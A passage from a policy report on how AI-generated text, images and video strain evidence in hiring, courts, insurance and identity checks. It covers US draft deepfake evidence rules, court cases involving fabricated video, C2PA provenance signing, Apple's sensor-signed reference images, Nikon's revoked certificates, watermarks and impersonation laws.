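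Limits also bring back part of the old signal. A scientist who can submit only six applications a year has to choose their six best ideas, so each application again shows that its author chose it over other ideas. A job website could do the same by letting each applicant mark a few applications a month. It would first have to stop people from opening extra accounts, which is easier for the NIH and STOC because their applicants have public careers.

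### When the text is the product

These measures matter only when a text is used as evidence about its author, and often it isn't. A customer reading boiler instructions needs them to be clear and correct, and the manufacturer gains nothing by finding out whether a person wrote them.

| Text | What the reader needs to know | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manual | Whether it is clear and accurate | Test the instructions |
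| Mathematical paper | Whether the proof is correct | Check the proof |
| Talk based on that paper | Whether the speaker understands it | Ask questions |
| Student essay | Whether the student can reason unaided | Supervise the work or question the student |
| Cover letter | Whether the applicant is able and interested | A short test, a work trial, a limit on applications |
| Story in a magazine for human authors | Whether a person wrote it | Know the writer |

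STOC can welcome AI and still ask for a video because a proof in a paper is right or wrong regardless of who found it, but the audience at a talk learns little from a speaker who can't explain the proof.

An admissions essay can show an applicant's motives and experience as well as their writing ability. Essays for policy programmes used to test the kind of writing that graduates would do at work, but graduates may now do that writing with AI. Isley and colleagues therefore argue that universities should decide what they want to learn from the essay before they decide what help to allow. If they want to learn about the applicant's motives and experience, it does no harm for a non-native speaker to use a model to explain them clearly, provided that the facts are true. To find out how well the applicant writes alone, universities need a supervised sample.

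Where the content matters more than the author's unaided skill, disclosure can replace a ban. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that authors may use such text if they disclose substantive uses and take full responsibility for the work. This rule is easier to follow than a ban, but it relies on people admitting something that may count against them. The admissions officers marked down essays they only suspected of AI use, and an applicant who expects that reaction has good reason not to disclose. An author whose readers mainly check whether the argument holds has less to lose by disclosing.

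## Photographs and video as evidence in courts, insurance and identity checks

Generated images are a bigger problem for insurers and online shops than for courts. A lawyer who doubts a photograph can question the witness who vouches for it, but an insurer or online shop usually has no such witness. It receives an image from a stranger who wants money, and nobody else has a reason to dispute it.

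### The witness behind the photograph

When a lawyer shows a US jury a photograph of a road junction, a witness who knows the place usually testifies that the photograph shows it accurately. The witness need not have taken the photograph. If nobody saw what a security camera recorded, someone who runs the system can explain how it stores video and how they made the copy. The court relies on a person or a process as well as on the image.

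Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts, sets a low threshold for authenticating evidence. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. A judge who suspects that a video is fake should still admit it if a reasonable juror could find it genuine. The jury then decides how much to believe.

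*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes how Iowa's highest court applied the state's version of the rule. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and the tattoo on the man's hand. The police never found the device that recorded the video and could not establish the file's history. The defendant's lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this recording. The court held that the woman's testimony was enough, although she had not witnessed the abuse, and upheld the conviction.

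### How a judge caught a fabricated witness

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, plaintiffs representing themselves asked for judgment without a trial and supported the request with videos of people who appeared to be witnesses. Judge Victoria Kolakowski found the speakers robotic. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, they spoke in a monotone, used odd words and did not pause where people normally would. The video also looped, according to the order, which EDRM quotes. The judge could also compare it with another exhibit that seemed to show the same woman, Geri Haas, in a real conversation.

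At a hearing on 12 June 2025, the plaintiff Maridol Mendones said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits had died or could not be contacted. In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the files and explain why she should not end the case. Mendones tried to shift the blame for one video to Haas. The judge replied that the file's metadata (the information a device stores with a recording) listed an iPhone 6 Plus, eDiscovery Today (2025) reports. That phone cannot run Apple's AI features, which require at least an iPhone 15 Pro.

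A judge dismissed a lawsuit in September as a sanction over alleged deepfake video testimony, and in early November she refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

Robotic speech will be less help in future cases because video models keep improving. The other clues depend less on the quality of the fake. A court can ask to hear from the person in a video, and a forger who invented that person cannot produce them. Metadata is weaker evidence because anyone with the right software can edit it, and the judge relied on it only "assuming the veracity of the metadata".

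### The draft rule on deepfakes

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a separate procedure for alleged deepfakes. Draft Rule 901(c) has two steps:

1. The party that objects to an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated all or part of it with generative AI.
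2. If that party succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

The objecting party would normally have to give notice before the trial. If the judge admits the item, that party can still challenge it in front of the jury.

The second step is much harder to meet than the ordinary threshold. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness who recognises what a video shows will not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may have mistaken a deepfake for a real recording.

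Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested eight kinds of evidence that could satisfy the first step. The list, given in Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), includes missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a copy offered without the original file, and gaps in the chain of custody (the record of who has held an item since its creation). Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording.

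The draft would not have helped the defendant in the Iowa case, who had no specific evidence of fabrication. If he had found inconsistent timestamps, the woman's recognition would probably not have been enough, and the police had no device or file history to add. The court might then have excluded a genuine video. Under a stricter test, this risk would fall mainly on people who did not make the recording themselves.

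### Rule 707 and evidence that software produces

A second proposal, Rule 707, covers output that both sides agree came from AI. It would affect photographs when software interprets them, as when a prosecutor offers a facial recognition match through an employee who ran the search but does not know how the system works. A human expert who testified to the same match would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. The latest draft would apply the same requirements to the software. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain the system, although in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

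The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. Public comment closed in February 2026. A letter on the government's behalf, in papers for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), warned of possible effects on routine evidence. Doctors who interpret fetal heart monitors in court and crash investigators who use vehicle data recorders usually can't explain how the devices work internally. A party might have to hire another expert to do so, and the manufacturer may refuse to share the details.

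Supporters of the rule, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The revised draft covers only "artificial intelligence", while the first covered anything "machine-generated". This change addresses part of the government's objection, but the wording is still broad enough to cause disputes about which devices count.

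### Whether to wait

In May 2026 the committee concluded that courts did not need a deepfake rule for now, mainly because the problem had rarely come up. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, had surveyed federal judges that January, and 931 (45 per cent) replied. Only 15 of them had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Two-thirds of the 15 had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

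The committee is also unsure how to define the technology, and it can change a draft much more easily than a rule. According to Brinsa, Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, was willing to lose a year if that produced a better rule.

The survey cannot count fakes that nobody challenged, though. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice, and the committee learned of it because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI. The survey also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes, and a Virginia judge has called family cases a hotbed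 for fabricated images.

Rulemaking is also slow. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form. The committee plans to keep a draft of Rule 901(c) ready so that it can act without delay. But it has never published the draft for comment, so having it ready would save only the drafting time.

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, wants a bigger change, with judges instead of juries deciding whether evidence is authentic. She expects federal judges to go without new tools for at least three to five years, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Rule 901(c) would adopt part of her proposal by having the judge decide authenticity at the second step. Judges have no special skill at spotting fakes, but they can order a party to hand over the original file and hear from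 a forensic expert before the jury sees the evidence.

The committee discussed both draft rules with outside experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Neither is in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving closer to shelving the project.

Waiting is defensible while challenges are this rare, because judges can already demand original files and punish fabrication, as Kolakowski did. The case for waiting would be stronger if the courts also recorded fakes discovered after a trial or an indictment. Ontario is not waiting, and its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

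### How well people recognise generated images

Rules that leave authenticity to a jury assume that jurors can judge it. The paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) calls this an unstated premise of the federal rules.

Roca and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft used an online game to test how well people can tell real pictures from generated ones. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* analyses about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players around the world. They got 62 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and did best on portraits and worst on landscapes.

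The judgement of someone with that level of skill adds very little evidence about whether a photograph is fake. Suppose one photograph in 100 is fake, and a viewer is right 62 per cent of the time about real and fake pictures alike. A photograph that the viewer calls fake then has only about a 1.6 per cent chance of being fake, by the same formula as for flagged essays. Jurors have more time than players of a quick online game, and they hear other evidence. But image generators have improved since the study, so people would probably do worse on new pictures.

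At the Boston meeting, Shira Anderson of OpenAI doubted that any scientific method could detect AI images in future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people could not tell the output of recent models from authentic media. Both have worked on labelling and provenance systems, the main alternative to detection, so their employers have a stake in whether detection works. Norder's claim about human viewers nevertheless fits the Microsoft result.

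### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people deny genuine evidence, a benefit that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend.

In five survey experiments reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, published online in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024), more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses. Support was higher when the politician falsely called the story misinformation than when the politician apologised or said nothing. The false claim worked against written reports of a scandal but was largely ineffective against video.

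The video result suggests that people still gave recordings more weight than a bare denial. But the experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, so denying a real video may work better now. The study also measured support for politicians, whereas jurors hear the other side test a denial and have to reach a verdict together, so the results may not carry over to a trial.

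Courts already have some protection against unsupported claims that evidence is fake. The committee's draft note cites *United States v. Peterson*, in which an appeals court agreed that a trial judge could exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a court set aside a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

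*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar guidance for Canadian judges, who should neither accept a claim of fabrication merely because deepfake technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow*, the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

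If courts stopped accepting photographs and video, every wrongdoer caught on camera would benefit without even having to claim that the footage was fake. Losing this evidence would do the most harm where there is no other witness. The woman in the Iowa case was asleep, and without the video she might never have known a crime had taken place.

### Claims that nobody contests

An insurer that settles a car claim from photographs has no opposing lawyer to question the claimant. Neither do online shops that refund broken goods based on a picture, or employers who repay expenses based on a photographed receipt. The image may be the only evidence, and the person who sent it gains if it is accepted. A forger can also send many claims under different names, so this fraud scales much better than fabricating court exhibits, which exposes the forger to cross-examination.

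Figures on how common AI-generated fakes are remain scarce, and most come from companies that sell detection tools. AppZen, whose software checks expense claims, told the *Financial Times* that AI-generated receipts made up about 14 per cent of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. This doesn't show what proportion of all receipts are fake, and AppZen's software may miss the most convincing fakes.

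The insurer Allianz UK, which has an interest in publicising fraud but does not sell detection software, reported that cases involving doctored images, videos and documents rose by 300 per cent between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Much of this was simple editing with ordinary apps, such as changing the number plate in a photo of a damaged car. Neither company's figure measures how much money fraudsters obtained with the fakes, which an insurer would need to know to decide whether a better check is worth its cost.

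### Identity documents and selfies

Many banks open accounts remotely. The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence, then takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares the two faces. Opening an account this way is riskier than an ordinary login because the bank has no earlier record of the customer. A forger who supplies both the document and the face can make them match.

Entrust, which sells identity checks, reported that digital forgeries rose by 244 per cent in a year and accounted for 57 per cent of the document fraud it saw in 2024. The category includes any file that someone altered on a computer, so these figures do not measure the use of generative AI. They are compatible with the earlier finding that underground sellers of false documents still rely mainly on templates and image editing.

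Banks often ask applicants to turn their heads or hold the phone closer to show that a live person is present. In an injection attack, a fraudster feeds the app a fake video stream in place of the camera's picture. The app therefore has to establish that the video came from the phone's own camera, however carefully it checks the face.

A better check reads the chip in a passport instead of judging the document by its appearance. Most modern passports have a chip containing the holder's photograph and details, digitally signed by the issuing government. A phone can read the chip and verify the signature, which a forger cannot produce without the government's key. The bank still has to compare the applicant's face with the signed photograph, so injected video remains a threat. People without a passport need another route, and some will have to visit a branch or a post office.

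### What each path costs

Courts can keep accepting photographs as evidence because they can question a witness under oath about where a photograph came from. The police can strengthen that testimony by copying footage straight from a shop's recorder, logging everyone who handles it and calculating a hash of the file, so that any later change can be detected. The hash cannot show whether someone faked the video before the police collected it. A digital signature made by the camera at the moment of capture would partly solve this problem.

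Insurers can get the repair estimate directly from the garage and have claimants sign a statement that makes them liable to prosecution if they lie. These steps take an honest claimant a few minutes. A forger who uses a stolen identity has little to fear from the statement, but still has to involve a real garage.

The insurer can also send someone to look at the damage, or ask the claimant to film it live during a video call. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the claim. Suppose that ordinary photographs let 60 per cent of fake claims through. A video call costs $10 and lets 30 per cent through, while a visit costs $100 and lets 10 per cent through. Either check pays for itself when the share of fake claims, f, satisfies

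f > cost of the check / (reduction in the bypass rate × value of the claim)

| Value of the claim | Video call pays if fakes exceed | Visit pays if fakes exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.7% | 4% |
| $1,000 | 3.3% | 20% |
| $400 | 8.3% | 50% |
| $200 | 17% | Never |

The inputs are invented, and better injection tools would raise the call's bypass rate. An insurer could also visit a random sample of claimants, which would deter some fraud at a fraction of the cost because claimants would not know in advance whether an inspector was coming. Honest claimants would wait longer for their money, which matters to someone who needs the car for work.

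For small refunds, checking the photograph may cost more than it saves. If an employee paid $30 an hour spends two minutes on each picture, the check costs $1 per claim. On a $25 refund, a check that stops 70 per cent of fakes pays for itself once about 6 per cent of claims are false. If fakes improve and the check stops only 10 per cent of them, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. A shop with a lower share of false claims than that would lose less money by giving refunds without asking for a picture.

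But dropping the request for photographs would encourage more false claims, because some customers who would never fake a picture might still tick a box to make a false claim. A shop can limit this by setting a yearly total for automatic refunds on each account and asking for the goods back once a customer reaches it. This will mostly inconvenience new customers and those who have had several genuine breakages. Retiring photographs here does little to increase the liar's dividend, because only the shop was relying on them.

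## Provenance records: signing photographs at capture

A camera that signs each photograph at capture protects the file before the police or anyone else collects it. The signature goes into a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file. The record lists the device or program that made the file and any later changes. An editor, insurer or court can then check the record and rely less on how the picture looks.

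The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies formed in 2021 to unite a project led by Adobe with one led by Microsoft and the BBC. The coalition calls its records Content Credentials. It had more than 200 members by January 2025, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with agencies in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

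Image generators can also sign their output, which helps honest users disclose that they used AI. These signatures do little to stop forgers, who can choose a generator that doesn't sign. The records that cameras sign therefore matter more for keeping photographs usable as evidence.

### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard.

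1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of statements that includes the hash, the camera model and the time. It signs the manifest with a private key in its hardware, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
3. It attaches a certificate, in which an organisation known as a certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to a camera of that make.
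4. The photographer crops the picture. This changes the file, so the editing program calculates a new hash, writes a second manifest that lists the crop and includes the first manifest, and signs it with its own key.
5. A reader's software recalculates the hash of the cropped picture, checks both signatures, and looks up the certificates on a trust list, which names the authorities whose certificates it should accept.

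In simplified notation, with H for the hash function:

M₁ = [H(original), camera, time], s₁ = Sign(camera's key, M₁)

M₂ = [H(cropped), edits, M₁, s₁], s₂ = Sign(editor's key, M₂)

If someone pastes a boat into the cropped picture, the picture's hash no longer matches M₂, and changing M₂ would invalidate the signature s₂. The forger can delete the whole record and sign a new one, but not with the camera's key.

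C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, keeps the earlier entries as each edit adds a new one. But a reader who has only the cropped picture cannot recalculate the original's hash and must trust that the editing program started from the photograph the camera signed, so the record is only as reliable as its least reliable signer.

The trust list exists because anyone can create a certificate bearing a famous camera maker's name. According to the NSA guidance, software built on an early version of the standard trusted such certificates, and C2PA then introduced the list. C2PA (2025) explains that any certificate authority that meets the list's rules can join, and that a separate list covers the services that certify when someone signed a file. A temporary list was in use until C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one.

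### What a valid record shows

If every check succeeds, the reader knows that nobody has changed the file since the last signature and that the signer holds a certificate from a listed authority. Whether the statements in the record are accurate depends on the signer. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid record does not prove that the content is true. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

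A camera's signature does not show whether the people in the photograph were acting. A forger can also get a valid signature by photographing an AI-generated image on a good monitor, unless the camera checks for this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a screen.

The signed record usually doesn't cover the caption. If someone posts a genuine photograph of a 2019 flood as this week's, the signed date shows that the caption is false, but only to people who look at the record. Young and colleagues want checking tools to ignore unsigned metadata, such as the date an ordinary camera stores, because anyone can edit it.

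Even an accurate record can help discredit a genuine photograph. Young and colleagues describe a "reversal" attack, in which someone makes a trivial change to a real picture with an AI tool and posts the result. The tool correctly signs a record that it modified the image. If a website then displays only a label such as "AI-generated", viewers may dismiss the whole scene as fake, which would benefit any wrongdoer in the picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing which area changed, with a small copy of the original where possible, so that viewers can judge whether the edit mattered.

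### Why a missing record proves little

Most photographs have no record because most cameras do not sign them. Records are also easy to lose. The technology news site The Decoder found that videos from OpenAI's Sora kept their record when saved with the download button but lost it when saved by right-clicking. A screenshot removes the record too. Signing is usually optional, and the NSA guidance notes that people may leave out information for legitimate reasons, such as privacy.

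A short calculation shows how little a missing record reveals. Let q be the share of photographs that are fake and s the share of genuine ones that still have a valid record when someone sees them. If no fake has a valid record, then

share of unsigned photographs that are fake = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − s))

With one fake in every 100 photographs, the results are:

| Genuine photographs with a valid record | Unsigned photographs that are fake |
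|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 50% |

A missing record becomes strong evidence that a photograph is fake only when almost every honest photographer signs their photographs and almost every website keeps the record. Until then, a missing record should barely change a viewer's belief about whether the photograph is real.

### Cameras and phones that sign

Young and colleagues list several recent devices that support C2PA, including the Google Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Leica, Canon and Nikon. Sony also sells cameras that sign photographs, and said its service covered only still photographs as of December 2026. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now buy a licence to share proof that a camera took their picture.

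In September 2026 Apple launched a rival design, Apple Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro. Sam Gregory explains how it works in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). Gregory leads the human rights organisation WITNESS, has argued for signing cameras for more than a decade, and helped shape C2PA's principles. Apple briefed him before the launch.

Each iPhone sensor creates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. In the new mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any software processes it, together with the earliest time it could have taken the picture. The phone adds the latest possible time soon afterwards. If the user later chooses to "develop" the file, Apple's servers check the signatures, make the minimum changes needed to display the picture, and sign the result as a reference image. The user can edit the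 ordinary photograph freely and show the reference image beside it, so viewers can compare the two instead of trusting an editing program's list of changes.

Apple Security Research promises that a reference image is a real photograph taken by a real iPhone sensor within a known period. Someone who photographs a screen still gets a genuine reference image of a screen. Apple also runs a private AI model that looks for sensor data with unexpected physical characteristics, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not say whether the model catches photographed screens. Developers raised the same objection about photographed screens, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

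A signing device has to be secure against its owner as well as against strangers, because a forger can buy a camera and try to make it sign a file that did not come from its sensor. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't give high-confidence results unless it keeps the signing process in a protected part of its hardware. They consider phones more manageable than personal computers, which are the hardest case because the owner can replace any program on them.

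C2PA began certifying products in 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to the tests that allow a device to use the Bluetooth or Wi-Fi name. But Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated picture that checking software accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the programme's highest security rating. Even the top rating may therefore be too weak for a dispute in which a forger stands to gain a lot.

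### What platforms do with the records

A record is useful to the public only if it survives being posted on a social network. YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label in 2024 and first used it on a video from Truepic, a company that sells authentication tools, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). Since then, most tests of whether records survive posting have used AI-generated files, which are easy to produce in quantity.

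For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a valid provenance record, and posted it on eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own four of the eight platforms, sit on the coalition's steering committee. The test used only one video, so it can't establish a failure rate.

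In a larger test in 2025, the news site Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
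| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Some failures began before the upload, since Meta's own image tool did not seem to add Content Credentials. Results also varied with the device used for uploading. Platforms can base labels on other signals too, so these rates do not measure how often a record survives.

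The tests did not include signed photographs from cameras, but a platform that strips every provenance record would strip theirs too, and the photographer would lose the proof. California will require large platforms to keep such records from January 2027.

### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, as part of a service aimed mainly at news organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. A contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, known as Horshack, then showed that the camera could be used to sign images fraudulently. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It later told users by email that it would revoke every certificate, and Nikon Rumors reproduced the email in *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*.

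The suspension had little immediate effect on the forgeries. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. A camera that already had one went on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which a forger had no reason to do.

Revoking the certificates was the right next step, but it works only if the software that checks a photograph also checks for revocation. PetaPixel reported that online tools still accepted images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked, even though C2PA's software kit includes code for this check. heise online's *Photo news* also found that other checking sites still accepted the false images. Unlike a bank, which can itself refuse payments on a cancelled card, Nikon had to depend on every website and app that checks photographs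 to enforce the revocation.

Revocation removes the proof from honest photographers' genuine pictures as well as from forgeries. A time stamp can protect pictures signed before a fault appears, but Nikon's fault was probably there from the first day, which would leave no safe earlier period. Nikon promised a fix, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

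According to Gregory, Apple's design lets it revoke the images from a single sensor if several of them look physically wrong. This would limit the damage from one tampered phone, but a flaw in the design would affect every phone that shares it.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Records are easily removed from pictures, so engineers combine them with invisible watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that software can detect later. A fingerprint here is a "soft" hash. Unlike the hash in a signed record, which changes with any edit, it stays almost the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so a service can compare it with a database of known images.

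| | Signed record | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Attached to the file | In the pixels | In a database |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often survives | Often still matches |
| What it holds | A full history of the file | A short code | A link to a stored entry |
| Main weakness | Anyone can remove it | Skilled attackers can remove or forge it | Different pictures can match |

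Young and colleagues worked out what can be concluded about a file by checking its provenance record, watermark and fingerprint together. They listed 60 combinations of results, such as a missing record with a detectable watermark and a matching fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of these, the file still had a valid record attached. In the other four, the record was missing or did not match, but a watermark led to a stored copy of the record whose hash matched the picture. The fingerprint never gave high confidence by itself.

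These are counts of possible outcomes, not estimates of how often each one happens. The exercise also assumed that a company created and signed the media in a secure data centre, so its results apply better to AI-generated images than to camera photographs.

A watermark can recover a photograph's lost provenance record, but the picture must still match the hash in that record. If a platform removes the record and also recompresses the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the tool can only detect that someone or something modified the file. Young and colleagues think public tools should avoid showing such uncertain results because people may trust them too much.

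The public needs a detector to check pictures for watermarks, but an attacker can query the same detector repeatedly to learn how to remove or forge the mark. Young and colleagues suggest using several watermarks or separate keys. They also cite research in which attackers removed invisible watermarks almost completely with little loss of image quality.

The NSA guidance is more favourable to fingerprints. It recommends "Durable Content Credentials", which combine the signed record with a watermark and a fingerprint. An organisation uses the fingerprint to find the original in its own archive, and a person checks the match. Young and colleagues reject fingerprints for high-confidence checks, partly because a large database is expensive, but keep them for forensic investigators. The difference probably reflects scale. A newsroom can compare a suspicious picture with its own few million photographs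 by hand when necessary, while a public tool would have to search billions of images without human help.

### The cost of a signing device

The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 in the United States, according to Apple (2026). Buying one for each of 20 reporters would cost about $24,000, which many news organisations could afford. But an insurer with a million customers can't reasonably ask them all to buy a particular phone before they report minor damage.

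Institutions that own their cameras can adopt signing first. The NSA guidance suggests signing crime scene photographs and using it in evidence collection. A police force chooses its own cameras, can keep the original files in read-only storage, and does not need a social network to preserve the records. Scientists could sign images in the microscope that takes them, but some laboratories would have to replace expensive equipment.

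Apple did not offer Reference Image in China at launch, citing regulatory requirements. Buyers in the European Union could view and develop reference images but not take them. A journalist's ability to prove that a photograph is genuine may thus depend on the country where they bought the phone, as well as on money.

### Photographers under threat

A signature can expose the person who took the picture. If a camera uses the same certificate for every photograph, anyone who compares two records can tell that the same camera signed both. A protester who once posted a signed holiday snap under their own name could unknowingly identify themselves by anonymously posting a signed picture of police violence. Leaving the name and location out of the record does not solve this, because the certificate still links the pictures.

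Microsoft has described ways to weaken the link between a signature and its signer, from pseudonyms to full anonymity, and has released a prototype of the strongest methods. Apple puts the same signature on every finished reference image, so a viewer learns only that some iPhone took it. Gregory praises this design for separating trust from identity and for not needing the phone's location.

The photographer still has to trust Apple, whose servers check each device's signature before replacing it with the shared one. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected to this dependence. A photographer who mainly fears a local employer or militia may well accept that risk. Someone who fears a government with legal power over Apple may be safer with an unsigned picture and a trusted journalist who can vouch for it.

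### Who decides which signatures count

Whoever maintains the trust list has power over whose photographs people believe. C2PA says an administering authority vets each product before it appears on the list of approved products. The rules for joining are public, but Google and Sony, which make signing devices, have both sat on the steering committee, and a small maker of camera apps has to meet security requirements that larger competitors helped write.

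Some strictness is necessary because one careless signer can put false records into circulation for everyone. The Nikon episode suggests that the rules should be stricter in at least one way, by requiring approved checking tools to reject revoked certificates. But a strict list can exclude the devices that poorer users own, including older phones without the required hardware.

Apple chose to control its own signatures outside C2PA's trust system. It therefore doesn't depend on the committee, but courts and newsrooms now have to decide separately whether to trust two kinds of proof. If other phone makers do the same, verification software will become more complicated and more likely to label some genuine records as unknown.

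### Honest pictures without a signature

People without signing devices may lose credibility. The NSA guidance warns that if Content Credentials become widespread, the public may suspect any picture without them. Young and colleagues expect similar scepticism, and mention ordinary people who record human rights abuses without access to formal tools.

The earlier formula shows how unfair this could become. If 90 per cent of genuine photographs worldwide have valid records, a photograph without one has about a 9 per cent chance of being fake. In a poor region where only 10 per cent of genuine photographs have records, and fakes are no more common than elsewhere, that chance is about 1 per cent. A viewer who applies the worldwide figure there will overestimate the chance of a fake about eightfold.

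An institution can reduce the harm by using a valid record only as a reason to check less. An insurer could pay a claim at once when the photographs have a valid record and the customer has a long history with the company, and inspect the rest as usual, without rejecting anyone for lacking a signature. Customers with older phones would still wait longer for their money, and the insurer would have to keep paying inspectors while the number of unsigned claims fell.

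## Laws against impersonation and unlabelled synthetic media

Signed records can protect photographs, but nobody signs an ordinary phone call. A government can instead try to protect unsigned evidence like this by law, and it has four possible targets.

| Target | What the law does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The deceptive act | Punishes someone who misleads people with a fake | US rules on robocalls and impersonation |
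| The forging tool | Makes a company answerable for what customers do with its cloning software | A US proposal on suppliers |
| The unmarked output | Requires a label or hidden mark on synthetic media | Laws in the EU, California and India |
| The person's likeness | Gives people rights over copies of their face and voice | A Danish proposal, the US NO FAKES bill |

### Punishing the deception

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires callers to get consent before making most calls to mobile phones with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Companies may still call people with an AI voice if they follow the existing rules on recorded calls. The law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI*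 (2024) that the FCC's press release (2024) overstated the ruling by announcing that it made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

A 2025 Supreme Court decision made the ruling easier to challenge, because courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the act. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025) predicts disputes over whether a copy of a real person's voice is "artificial". In February 2026 a federal appeals court relied on the Supreme Court's decision to reject the FCC's requirement of written consent for telemarketing robocalls (Womble Bond Dickinson, *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*). Recorded messages would probably remain covered whatever the courts decide about AI, because the act also names prerecorded voices.

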